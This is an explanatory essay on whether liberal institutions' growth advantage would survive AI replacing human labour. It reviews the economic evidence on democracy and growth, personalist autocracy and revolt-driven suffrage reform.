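# Will liberal institutions keep their growth advantage once AI substitutes for human labour?

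## What is the claim that liberal institutions grow faster, and why would AI put it in doubt?

Liberal institutions are competitive markets, secure property and contract, the rule of law, free speech and association, and elected government. Over the past two centuries, countries with these institutions have mostly been richer than countries without them, and many economists think the institutions are part of the reason. One common explanation is that a modern economy needed millions of educated people who could choose their jobs, start firms and keep what they earned, so a government that left them free ended up with a richer country, more tax revenue and a stronger army. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots would undercut that explanation if they did the work instead. Free countries might then stop outgrowing unfree ones, and rulers might see less reason to allow freedom.

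Daron Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) uses "institutions" to mean both the economic arrangements that shape incentives (property rights, contract law, market regulation, public schooling) and the political arrangements that determine who holds power and what limits it. In Acemoglu's data, the 12 richest countries have about 63 times the average income per person of the 11 poorest, and countries that score higher on a World Bank index of the rule of law are generally much richer. These comparisons measure levels of income, while the growth advantage is faster long-run growth in income per person than in comparable countries with closed institutions. A country can be rich because it has oil, and a rich country can stagnate, so high income alone doesn't show a growth advantage.

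*Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) compares yearly growth rates for 184 countries between 1950 and 2004. In the years when they grew, rich countries grew more slowly than poor ones. The richest group, excluding oil states, grew in 84 percent of years, by 3.9 percent on average, and shrank by an average of 2.3 percent in the others. The poorest group grew in only 56 percent of years, by 5.4 percent on average, and shrank by an average of 5.4 percent in the others. Averaged over all years, growth was roughly 2.9 percent a year for the richest group and 0.6 percent for the poorest. The rich countries' advantage therefore seems to lie mostly in having fewer and milder slumps. The comparison is flawed, though, because it sorts countries by their income in 2000, near the end of the period, so a country that had grown steadily for any reason ended up in the rich group.

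### The parts come separately

Most countries have some liberal institutions but not others. In the same book's list of the thirty richest countries in 2000, Singapore came seventh by income and 109th on a widely used index of democracy. It had open markets and dependable courts but little political competition. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait were also on the list and ranked between 135th and 156th out of 159 on democracy, but their income came mainly from oil.

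China is the largest mixed case. After 1978 its government let farmers keep what they produced beyond a quota and then let private firms grow, while the Communist Party kept its monopoly of power. South Korea began its boom in a similar way in the 1960s, under military rule. *Rents and Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) describes how Samsung, then an obscure firm, took apart an American microwave oven in 1976 to learn how it worked. Its first two copies melted, but by 1987 it had a fifth of the world market for microwave ovens. This was catch-up growth, which comes from adopting technology that richer countries already use. Frontier growth comes from inventing new technology, and the case for liberal institutions is usually thought to be stronger there.

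An institution can exist for some people and not for others. English planters in colonial Barbados held their plantations securely, as Acemoglu points out, but most of the population were slaves who did not own even their own labour. Elites have often had secure property, but the claim about growth concerns secure property for nearly everyone.

### Closed and open orders

North, Wallis and Weingast start from violence to explain why a ruler would keep an economy closed even though openness makes it richer. In a land without a government, if one of two armed leaders disarms, the other can kill him, so both stay armed and fight. They can stop if they divide the territory and each accepts the other's control of the land, labour and trade in his half, provided that these yield more in peace than in war. The extra yield is a rent, meaning income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed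 to keep it in use. Each leader can see that the other would lose his rent by attacking, which makes the promise of peace a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because whoever makes it could not easily break it.

Real ruling coalitions also include priests, merchants, judges and officials, but the bargain is the same. Each member gets privileges, and one of the most valuable is the right to form an organisation whose agreements the state will enforce, such as a trading company. This right is profitable only while few people have it. If anyone could open a rival company, the members would lose their profits, and with them their reason to keep the peace. Monopoly therefore holds the state together as well as enriching the people at the top. The three authors call this arrangement a limited-access order (here also a closed order). The economist Arnold Kling, in *North,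 Weingast, and Wallis*, compares its government to a crime syndicate that admits every group capable of organised violence and shuts everyone else out of the best positions.

The price is that an outsider with a better idea cannot found the firm that would carry it out.

In an open-access order, anyone who meets a few impersonal requirements may form a firm, party or association and have the law protect it. Britain opened company formation in this way in 1844, when founders could register a company without a special grant. The United States had about two hundred business incorporations between 1776 and 1800, and 4.7 million corporations in 1997. People in such a society still seek rents just as hard, but a large profit attracts competitors who reduce it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called the process by which new products and firms ruin old ones creative destruction. Politics works similarly,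 because an opposition party gains by exposing a government that hands out favours. Economic and political openness also support each other. A free economy produces organisations that the government does not control and that can fight back when it threatens them, and competitive elections make it harder for a government to close markets for its friends.

The book estimates that perhaps 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, had open access orders when it was published. Kling takes the theory to mean that a society is either open or closed, which fits poorly with Singapore. But the book does distinguish fragile, basic and mature closed orders. It also calls the theory a conceptual framework and offers its historical cases as illustrations, so the theory is better read as a possible explanation than as a tested result.

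Acemoglu and James Robinson divide the world along similar lines. Inclusive economic institutions give incentives and opportunities to a broad cross-section of society, and extractive ones do not. Economic institutions depend on political ones, which count as inclusive only if power is widely spread and the state is strong enough to enforce its rules. Somalia's clans share power widely but have hardly any state, so its political institutions don't qualify. Neither do China's, because power there is narrowly held even though the state is strong. South Korea had the same combination as China until it became democratic. Acemoglu and Robinson think the combination is unstable. They call China's boom "extractive growth" and compare it to the Soviet Union's from the late 1920s to the 1970s. In 2012, and again in 2019, they predicted that China's growth would fade because rulers with unchecked power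 eventually use it in ways that harm the economy.

The two theories disagree about how a closed country opens. North, Wallis and Weingast argue that members of the elite first turn their privileges into rights among themselves, then widen access when that benefits them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites never open up willingly and that the people they exclude have to force them. Under the first theory, AI's effect on opening depends on whether elites would still benefit from open entry once machines did the work. Under the second, it depends on whether a strike, a riot or a refusal to fight would still hurt anyone in power.

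### Six routes from openness to growth

Schooling is the route from liberal institutions to growth that depends most plainly on labour. A leader's winning coalition is the set of supporters he must keep satisfied to stay in office. He can buy the support of a small coalition with money and posts, but when the coalition is half the electorate, private favours cost too much and it is cheaper to provide goods that everyone can use, such as education. Employers who needed skilled workers also had reason to favour schools.

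Free movement of talent matters because nobody knows in advance who will have good ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of the early American patent system, which charged every applicant the same fee and produced inventors from a wide range of backgrounds. They contrast it with South Africa's Colour Bar, which kept black workers out of every skilled occupation.

Schumpeter argued that economies grow when new firms displace old ones. In Mexico, Carlos Slim acquired the telephone monopoly intact in 1990 and kept it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that this cost Mexico 1.8 percent of national income a year between 2005 and 2009. Bill Gates also tried to exert market power, but American authorities took Microsoft to court.

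People build and save when their investments are secure, because they expect to keep the proceeds. Chinese farm output grew rapidly after 1978 with little more than this assurance.

Liberal institutions also spread information. Market prices reflect what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own wants and costs, and a free press reports what officials would like to hide. Soviet planners had neither, and struggled to send labour and capital where they were most useful.

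The last route is the correction of bad policy. Voters can do this without knowing which policy is best, as long as they notice when things are going badly and remove the people in charge. If the growth advantage consists of fewer and milder slumps, this mechanism may account for much of it.

| Route | Works mainly through | What a closed country would need in order to do without openness |
|---|---|---|
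| Schooling and skills | Labour | Machines with the skills that schools now produce |
| Free movement of talent | Labour and ideas | Machines that invent and manage as well as the people it shuts out |
| New firms displacing old ones | Ideas and capital | A ruler willing to let new technology ruin his own supporters |
| Secure investment | Capital | A ruler whom investors trust not to seize their assets |
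| Information from prices and a free press | Ideas | Another source of knowledge about wants, costs and failures |
| Correction of bad policy | Policy, and so all of the above | A ruler who hears of mistakes and gives them up |

Only the top two rows depend mainly on labour. Replacing workers with machines would not in itself make a ruler trustworthy or willing to let his friends go bankrupt.

### The argument for doubt

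Labour-substituting AI means AI and robots that do tasks in place of people, so that output can grow without more or better-skilled workers. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. If it is above 1, a country can keep growing by adding machines alone, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, shrinks as it does so. If it is below 1, the tasks that still need people limit growth.

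1. Liberal institutions cause faster long-run growth.
2. Much of this effect has come through people, because open countries school more of them and let them move to the work they do best.
3. Rulers granted and kept liberal institutions partly because they needed those people to work, invent, pay taxes and fight.
4. AI and robots come to do most of these things in people's place.
5. So rulers lose part of their reason to keep liberal institutions (from 3 and 4).
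6. A closed government can obtain the other benefits of openness without opening up, or can grow just as fast without them.
7. So liberal countries no longer grow faster than closed ones (from 2, 4 and 6).

In *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), Moritz von Knebel defends most of this. Von Knebel reviewed the literature on why democracies arose and, separately, why they lasted, and concluded that automation threatens both. Governments would need fewer educated workers and fewer soldiers. AI could process the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners, and if AI systems did most of the inventing, von Knebel sees no obvious reason why democracies would be better at it. Von Knebel concedes that studies disagree on whether democracies are more inventive even now.

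Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take the other side in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They examine whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold with very advanced AI, and conclude that most would and that some would become stronger. Error correction, for instance, becomes more valuable when the future is harder to predict and a bad ruler could stay in power longer.

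Part of this disagreement arises because the doubt has two conclusions. Step 5 is about whether rulers still have a reason to keep these institutions, and step 7 is about whether countries that have them still outcompete their rivals. Goldstein and Salib write mainly about which institutions would work best, and someone could accept all of that and still fear that rulers would drop them.

Rulers have often preferred a larger share of a smaller economy. South Korea has become about twenty times richer per person than North Korea, yet the North's government has changed little, so a growth advantage is not enough by itself to make a ruler open up. Democracies could also survive the loss of that advantage. Their citizens might keep liberal institutions for the sake of freedom, and an elected leader who wanted to end them would still have to get past courts, rivals and voters. Von Knebel's second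 list, of reasons why democracies lasted, includes winning wars as well as growing richer, so rivalry between states matters even to people who care little about income.

The third step, about why rulers granted rights, is a historical claim. The sixth step seems to me to need the most defence, because it has to cover four of the six routes in the table.

### How far AI had replaced workers by late 2026

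The fourth step is about what would happen if further progress let machines do most of the work. The economy of late 2026 was a long way from that.

AI use was spreading quickly. About a quarter of American businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Willison (2026) calculated from the same survey, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, that the share among firms with 250 or more employees was 40.7 percent in October. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, so part of the rise since then reflects the new wording.

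Employment had moved much less. When the Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total number of staff over the previous six months, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers had been nearly the same two years earlier. The survey can miss jobs that firms never created, and it predates most of 2026. But Federal Reserve economists, who finished most of their analysis in June, also found small and mixed effects on the labour market and small effects on productivity, with most firms using AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Building data centres also creates jobs, and Lichtenberg compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at these sites.

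AI substitution would probably show first in call centres, where the work consists of talking and typing. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) estimates that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. The decline coincides with the spread of chatbots, but that alone cannot rule out other causes. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still adding jobs, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

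## How large is the growth advantage, and how certain is it?

The argument for doubt begins with the claim that liberal institutions cause faster long-run growth. Most large studies test only one part of that claim, the effect of elected government, because countries usually become democratic at a known date, so economists can compare incomes before and after. Typical estimates are that democracy raises income per person by 10 to 20 percent over a few decades. Economists still disagree about whether autocracies in general fall behind or only those ruled by one person.

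### Income after a country becomes democratic

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only when several democracy ratings agreed, because any single rating contains errors. By this measure, countries became democratic 122 times and stopped being democratic 71 times.

Democracies may be richer because of their history or culture, so "Democracy Does Cause Growth" compares each country with itself over time. But income usually dips in the years before a country democratises, since slumps help to bring down dictators. Economies tend to recover from slumps under any government, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the recovery look like an effect of democracy. The paper therefore controls for each country's income in each of the previous four years. In effect, it compares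 countries that democratised after a slump with countries that had a similar slump and stayed autocratic.

Their main equation is:

y(t) = β·D(t) + γ₁·y(t−1) + γ₂·y(t−2) + γ₃·y(t−3) + γ₄·y(t−4) + country constant + year constant + error

Here y is the logarithm of income per person, and D is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country constant accounts for permanent differences between countries, and the year constant accounts for shocks that hit the whole world. The estimate of β is 0.787 percent, which is the gain in income per person in the first year of democracy. Most of that gain carries over to later years, because the four γ's add up to 0.963, and each further year of democracy adds another 0.787 percent. The total gain grows ever more slowly towards 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent. After 25 years it is about 17 percent, which the paper describes as about 20.

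The standard error of the 25-year figure is 5.3 percentage points, so a true effect of roughly 7 to 27 percent would fit the data. Estimates from eleven other versions of the model ranged from 8.5 to 29.5 percent.

The equation could still mislead if something else, such as a new generation of reformers, brought both elections and growth. To guard against this, the paper uses the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. A country is more likely to democratise when neighbours with a similar political past have just done so, and the timing of the neighbours' changes has little to do with the country's own reformers. Using only the changes these waves predict, the paper estimates a gain of about 25 percent after 25 years. This method would fail if neighbours also passed on their booms and slumps. The paper tries to remove such effects by controlling for trade and regional economic shocks,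 and the estimates stay similar, though some become less precise.

In the main model, democracy raises income to a higher path over decades, after which income grows no faster than before. A 20 percent gain over 25 years amounts to a temporary growth advantage of about 0.7 percentage points a year. An alternative version of the model, in which democracy permanently raises the growth rate, gives a larger gain after 25 years. A permanent advantage is hard to distinguish from one that fades slowly in fifty years of data.

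"Democracy" in this study means competitive elections with some checks on the executive. The countries that qualified in 2010 included Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal. The authors point out that democratising North Korea would make it more like these countries than like South Korea. The estimate therefore measures the effect of an average electoral democracy, and is weak evidence about the effect of the full set of liberal institutions.

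### How democracy seems to raise income

The same authors looked for changes after democratisation that could explain the gain. In their main model, 25 years after democratisation, primary-school enrolment was about 19 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, secondary enrolment was 18 percent higher, and child mortality was 21 percent lower. Tax revenue as a share of national income was about 16 percent higher, and governments carried out more market reforms. Investment seemed to rise and riots to become rarer, but these results were less consistent across methods.

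They found no effect on total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of capital and labour does not explain. Economists often use it as a rough measure of technology and efficiency. The estimate was slightly negative but too imprecise to rule out a gain of about 4 percent. Still, democracies in this sample seem to have grown richer mainly by schooling people, keeping them healthy and perhaps investing more, rather than by using their resources more efficiently. This supports the second step in the argument for doubt, that much of the advantage has come through people. However, market reform and investment don't depend on labour in the same way, and the estimates don't show how much each channel contributed.

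The gain from democracy did not depend on how rich a country was when it democratised. It was somewhat larger where more people had secondary schooling, but there was no similar pattern for primary or university education.

### How well the estimate has held up

*Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, by Markus Eberhardt, re-examined the data and found that dropping a small number of deliberately chosen observations changed the results noticeably. When Eberhardt let the effect of democracy differ between countries and allowed for shocks that hit many countries at once, the long-run effect was still positive, but only about half as large.

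Earlier research was more divided. Acemoglu and colleagues say the older literature, including a 2008 meta-analysis by Doucouliagos and Ulubaşoğlu, reached no firm conclusion, and they suspect that much of the disagreement arose because few researchers properly allowed for the dip before democratisation. More recent work mostly agrees with them. In a 2025 review of what democracies deliver, the political scientist Maya Tudor counted 15 peer-reviewed global studies from the past decade. Thirteen found a positive effect on growth. Of the other two, one found the effect only in countries that already had strong institutions, and one found that democracy worked indirectly, through schooling and political stability. The usual estimate was a long-run gain of 10 to 20 percent. However, the studies cover many of the same countries and years, so they are far from 15 independent tests.

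### Which liberal institutions matter?

In *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024) tried to separate the effects on growth of different parts of liberal democracy. They used ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks experts on each country to score things like press freedom and the independence of courts. Their data cover 157 countries from 1959 to 2018. They counted a country as having an institution once its score for that institution rose above the average for the whole sample.

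They estimated a separate gain for each country that crossed this line, using the countries that never crossed it as a comparison group to measure how worldwide forces such as oil prices and financial crises had affected growth. They then plotted each country's gain against the number of years it had kept the institution.

For liberal democracy as a whole, they found no significant gain in roughly the first 17 years. Income then rose steadily, and after 45 years it was more than 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The rise was nearly linear, at about 0.44 percentage points of extra growth a year, which they take as a sign that the growth effect is permanent. Other definitions of democracy gave different paths, and under one of them the gain faded after three decades.

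Of the individual institutions, freedom of expression, freedom of association and a legislature able to investigate and restrain the government had the largest long-run effects. Clean elections added about 5 percent within ten years and little after that. Courts that could restrain the government had a strong effect that faded after about 30 years. The rule of law, in the sense of equality before the law and individual liberties, had no separate effect.

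This ranking is uncertain, partly because the high positions of free expression, free association and legislative limits depend on the countries that have had them longest. Those countries may differ in other ways from recent democracies. The average gains across all countries, regardless of how long each had kept the institution, were 3.0 percent for free expression, 3.3 percent for free association and 1.1 percent for legislative limits, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The average for judicial limits was 7.8 percent and clearly positive. The comparison group for expression and association had only 25 countries. The model for legislative limits also failed a check on whether its comparison countries were suitable, although a version with a slightly different cut-off passed and gave similar results.

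The result for the rule of law is surprising, because secure property is central to most explanations of why liberal countries grow. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt suggest that many countries already had fairly good laws by 1959, or that the benefits take longer than 60 years to appear. Another possible explanation is that independent courts make property secure, so a comparison that includes both would attribute the benefits of secure property to the courts.

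If the ranking is right, the growth advantage depends less on labour, because free speech, free association and a strong legislature help mainly by exposing and correcting bad policy.

### Fewer and milder slumps

In the figures of North, Wallis and Weingast, the rich countries' advantage lay mostly in fewer and milder slumps. The following identity shows how much the slumps contribute:

average growth = (share of growing years × growth in those years) − (share of shrinking years × shrinkage in those years)

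The richest group of countries grew in 84 percent of years, at an average rate of 3.9 percent, and shrank in the other 16 percent, at an average rate of 2.3 percent. Together these give average growth of about 2.9 percent a year (0.84 × 3.9 − 0.16 × 2.3). The poorest group grew faster when it grew, at 5.4 percent, but did so in only 56 percent of years and shrank at 5.4 percent in the rest, so its average was about 0.6 percent (0.56 × 5.4 − 0.44 × 5.4). Nearly nine-tenths of the difference between the two averages arises because the poorest countries shrank more often and at a faster rate.

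*Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) repeats the exercise with newer data on 142 countries from 1950 to 2011. It compares countries with incomes above $20,000 per person in 2000, excluding the main oil states, with countries below $2,000.

| | Share of years with growth | Added by growing years | Lost in shrinking years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
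| Richest countries | 84% | 3.19 points | 0.37 points | 2.83% |
| Poorest countries | 63% | 2.48 points | 1.63 points | 0.85% |
| Difference | 21 points | 0.71 points | 1.26 points | 1.98 points |

(The figures in the top row don't quite add up because of rounding.)

Shrinking now explains 64 percent of the difference, much less than in the older data. The main reason is that the new figures imply growth of only about 3.9 percent in the poorest countries' good years, instead of 5.4. Such a large revision shows how uncertain the national accounts of poor countries are. The main conclusion still holds, however. If a poor country had kept its own growth rate in good years, but its bad years had been as rare and as mild as those of the rich countries, it would have grown by about 2.9 percent a year, slightly faster than the rich countries.

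The top three of the five income groups all grew 2.8 to 3.0 percent a year, so the richest countries had no growth advantage over the middle-income countries in the next two groups. Countries with incomes between $5,000 and $20,000 grew faster than the richest in good years but shrank faster in bad ones, which left their overall growth about the same.

The pattern also appears in the history of countries that are now rich. Broadberry and Wallis compared 18 European and New World countries in 1820–1870 and 1950–2008. Average growth rose from 1.40 to 2.55 percent a year, and about four-fifths of the improvement came from economies shrinking less. Britain's economy did better as the Industrial Revolution began because its bad years became less damaging. Growth in good years fell from 2.85 percent in 1700–1750 to 2.47 percent in 1750–1800, while the share of good years rose only from 52 to 54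 percent.

None of this proves that liberal institutions prevent slumps. Broadberry and Wallis think institutions are the underlying cause, because they make politics more stable, but they also discuss more direct causes, such as the changing structure of the economy. A country where most people have left farming suffers less from a bad harvest, whatever its institutions.

Studies that sort countries by type of government give more direct support. In *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, Carl Henrik Knutsen used data on more than 180 states going back to 1789 and found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, both between countries and within the same country over time. According to Tudor, autocracies have been over-represented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s.

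### China and the case for schooling first

China, the most famous of the fast-growing autocracies, has outgrown most democracies since 1978 without competitive elections, a free press or courts independent of the Communist Party. It counts as one country among 175 in the cross-country averages, which may seem too little weight for a country with more than a sixth of the world's people.

Tudor replies that the unity which helped the Party produce the boom also enabled it to carry out the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which killed people on a scale few events in history have matched. China's record therefore looks very different if one starts in 1949 instead of 1978. Starting with the fastest-growing countries also biases the comparison, because autocracies are common among the slowest too, and people rarely propose those as models. Democratic Botswana has been Africa's fastest-growing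 economy since the mid-twentieth century, though policymakers on the continent often admire Rwanda's growth under Paul Kagame.

These points answer the claim that autocracy is generally better for growth, but not the narrower claim that a well-organised autocracy with fairly open markets can grow quickly for decades. China did, and so did South Korea and Taiwan before they became democratic. Predictions that China was about to falter have also held up poorly. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* describes how its author expected China to stumble under Xi Jinping after the pandemic, but became less sure as the country took the lead in electric cars, solar panels and batteries.

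In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues used cases like these to argue that human capital (people's education and skills) is a more basic cause of growth than political institutions. They said poor countries often escape poverty under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions afterwards. They also objected that common measures of institutions record a government's choices rather than the limits on its power. A dictator who chooses not to seize property can score well even though nothing prevents him from seizing it.

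The order of events partly supports the view that schooling explains some of the growth credited to democracy. Tudor reports that in three-quarters of the countries that democratised, most people already had access to primary education. But Acemoglu and colleagues based their estimate on comparing each country with its own past, rather than educated countries with uneducated ones, and found that enrolment rose further after democratisation. This method removes only the differences between countries that stay fixed, so a country where schooling was already improving quickly could still distort the result. Schooling and democracy probably encourage each other, and nobody has measured precisely how much of the growth each one causes.

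Whether education or democracy contributed more to growth matters for the question about AI. If education was the main cause and democracy only accompanied it, then machines would replace what made liberal countries rich, and their institutions would have contributed less than their supporters believe.

### The penalty for one-man rule

Averages for autocracies combine very different governments. Under Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which ruled for most of the twentieth century, each president served a single six-year term and had to consult colleagues. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, by contrast, was a personalist autocracy, a dictatorship in which no party, army or council constrains the leader.

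*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that between 1961 and 2010, income per person grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.4 percent in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

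They then ran the equation of Acemoglu and colleagues, which includes four years of past income, with eight published lists of autocracies. Autocracies did significantly worse on five lists, and there was no clear difference on the other three. The results vary partly because the lists leave out different countries and years, and partly because they differ in how they treat hybrid regimes, which hold elections that the opposition has little chance of winning. The evidence that autocracy in general slows growth therefore depends partly on how countries are classified.

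The study then divided autocracies using six measures of one-man rule. Two showed a clear growth penalty for personalist regimes, which fell behind autocracies with working institutions by roughly 1 percent of income in the first year. One of these two measures rates how far a leader controls political offices and is free of restraint by the party and the army, and the other counts the branches of government that can block a change of policy. The remaining four measures showed no significant penalty. The six measures are weakly correlated, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, and they classify even Mao's China differently. The study therefore concludes that if autocracies suffer a growth penalty, it falls on the personalist ones.

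They found no significant difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies on any of the six measures, but this does not show that the two grow equally fast. In their first specification, the first-year advantage could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.65 percent in favour of democracies and about 0.7 percent in favour of institutionalised autocracies. The effect that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated, 0.79 percent, is just outside this range. An effect half that size, as in Eberhardt's reanalysis, is well inside it.

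The likely reasons for the penalty also vary with the measure. Blattman and colleagues found less private investment and more riots under personalist rule when they used the rating of leaders' control, and lower school enrolment, higher child mortality and more civil war when they used the count of bodies with a veto. Personalist rule was linked to lower productivity than in other autocracies on both measures. This may be because investors fear a ruler who can seize their property at will, or because subordinates are afraid to tell him about his mistakes.

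China after Mao counts as institutionalised on several of these measures, because leaders handed over power and the Party restrained them. Xi has since abolished the presidential term limit and weakened other checks, but the data end in 2010, so they don't cover any effect on growth.

### Do dictators exaggerate their growth?

All these studies rely largely on official statistics, and an autocrat can pressure the statistical office more easily than an elected leader can. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez tested for exaggeration by comparing reported output with countries' brightness at night in satellite images, which governments can't edit. Output and light usually rise together, but Martínez found that the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported output in autocracies than in democracies. This suggests that autocracies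 overstate their growth.

Small exaggerations of annual growth add up. If a country grew by 4 percent a year and reported 5, its official income would be 27 percent too high after 25 years, which is more than the gain from democracy in most estimates. If a new democracy stops exaggerating, its measured growth falls below what the old government would have reported, even if real growth is unchanged. Studies based on official figures would then understate the benefit of democracy. Night lights are an imperfect substitute for official figures, since a steelworks and a software company with equal output give off very different amounts of light.

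False figures could also distort the comparison between autocracies. The personalist penalty would be an illusion if one-man regimes under-reported their growth. Blattman and colleagues checked for this using Martínez's approach and found no consistent evidence of it.

### What can be relied on

The safest conclusion is that democracy does not slow growth on average. Tudor found no peer-reviewed global study from the past decade that reports a negative effect, and institutionalised autocracies are never significantly ahead in the main results of Blattman and colleagues. A positive effect is likely, and a long-run gain of 10 to 20 percent is a reasonable estimate. Spread over 25 years, that gain would add about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

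Elections can account for only a small part of an economic gap like the one between South and North Korea. Open markets and secure property may explain much of the rest, but studies of democratisation mostly leave them out, so the advantage of liberal institutions as a whole could be much larger than 20 percent.

The evidence is thinnest for frontier growth. These estimates come from countries that changed their form of government, most of which were far from rich. In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, average income under autocracy was about $2,000 per person. Countries that were democratic throughout, such as Britain and the United States, provide no evidence about the effect of switching, and Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt dropped them. Whether liberal countries are better at inventing new technology is a separate question.

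The results on one-man rule also affect the sixth step of the argument for doubt, which says that a closed government could use AI to get the benefits of openness without opening up. Autocracies with strong parties may have kept pace with democracies between 1960 and 2010 using human workers. If they did, AI could remove only the advantage liberal countries have over personalist dictatorships and any lead they have at the frontier.

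## Did rulers grant rights because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers?

The argument for doubt also rests on the historical claim that rulers granted and kept rights because they needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight. Most research on this concerns the vote, because laws record who gained it and when. The research gives more support to a different motive, as European elites seem to have extended the vote mainly when they feared a revolt. Rulers can have reason to fear a revolt even if they don't need the labour of the people revolting.

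### Fear of revolt

In 1831 Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament that nobody was more firmly against universal suffrage than he was. He wanted to widen the electorate, he said, "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why a frightened elite would not simply pay poor people to stay quiet, which would cost it less than giving up power. Their answer is that poor people would not believe the payments would last. The model has five steps:

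1. A rich minority rules a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot organise, so the elite pays them nothing.
2. Now and then, for instance in a slump or after a lost war, they can organise, and a revolt would succeed. It would destroy part of the country's wealth, but the poor would divide the rest and the elite would lose everything.
3. The elite can respond by taxing itself and handing out the money, or by giving everyone the vote.
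4. If it hands out money, it will stop when the danger passes, because nothing forces it to continue. The poor foresee this, so they expect money only in dangerous years.
5. If it gives them the vote, they are the majority, and the government they elect will tax the rich every year. The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back.

The outcome depends on how often a revolt is possible. Let y be a poor person's own yearly income, T the largest yearly transfer the elite could make to that person, q the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and β the value people put on next year's income relative to this year's. As steady yearly incomes, the two offers are worth:

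money in dangerous years only = y + T × [1 − β × (1 − q)]

the vote = y + T

T has a ceiling because the rich would move their capital into activities the state cannot tax if the tax rate rose above a certain level. Suppose y is 100, T is 50, β is 0.95, and a successful revolt would be worth 130 a year to each poor person.

| | Revolt possible in 20% of years | Revolt possible in 80% of years |
|---|---|---|
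| Money in dangerous years only | 112 | 140.5 |
| Revolt | 130 | 130 |
| The vote | 150 | 150 |

In the left-hand column, money is not enough to prevent a revolt, so the elite has to give the poor the vote to avoid losing everything. In the right-hand column, the poor can threaten revolt so often that they trust the elite to keep paying them, and the elite keeps its power. With these numbers, the outcome changes when revolt is possible in about 58 percent of years.

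A strong, permanent workers' movement can therefore make democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. The German government responded with a welfare state, while Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote. German men over 25 could vote in national elections after 1870, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers. Full democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat.

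In this model, the poor matter because they could seize the property of the rich, whether or not they are useful. A country whose machines did all the work would still have property to seize. A falling labour share would add to the pressure, because the poor gain more from a revolt when the rich own more. If inequality grew enough, the vote would no longer satisfy the poor. The threat would disappear if the state could defeat any revolt, which automated police and armies might make possible.

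### How well the revolt theory fits

British history fits the theory fairly well. Riots and machine-breaking preceded the Reform Act of 1832, which still left only 813,000 of about 24 million people with a vote. Parliament resisted further reform in the calmer 1850s but gave way in 1867, after a sharp economic slump and a riot in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

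Historians have also explained the 1867 Act as a bid for votes by the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that it would have been a strange way to win votes. The Act enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strong, and the party lost the next election.

Party competition explains women's suffrage better. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that suffragettes ever threatened a revolution, although they bombed railway stations, and credit changing social values instead. Teele (2020) found in *Women & the Vote* that in 44 percent of the countries where women gained the vote, they did so gradually, after some men already had it. In those countries, politicians who supported reform were typically in close contests and expected women to vote for their party.

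The threat of revolution is hard to measure, and domestic unrest may have the same causes as reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) therefore looks at revolutionary events abroad, which could inspire a country's own rebels and frighten its elite. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, one more such event elsewhere on the continent raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75 percent and was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. For example, in 1848, revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands (Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*).

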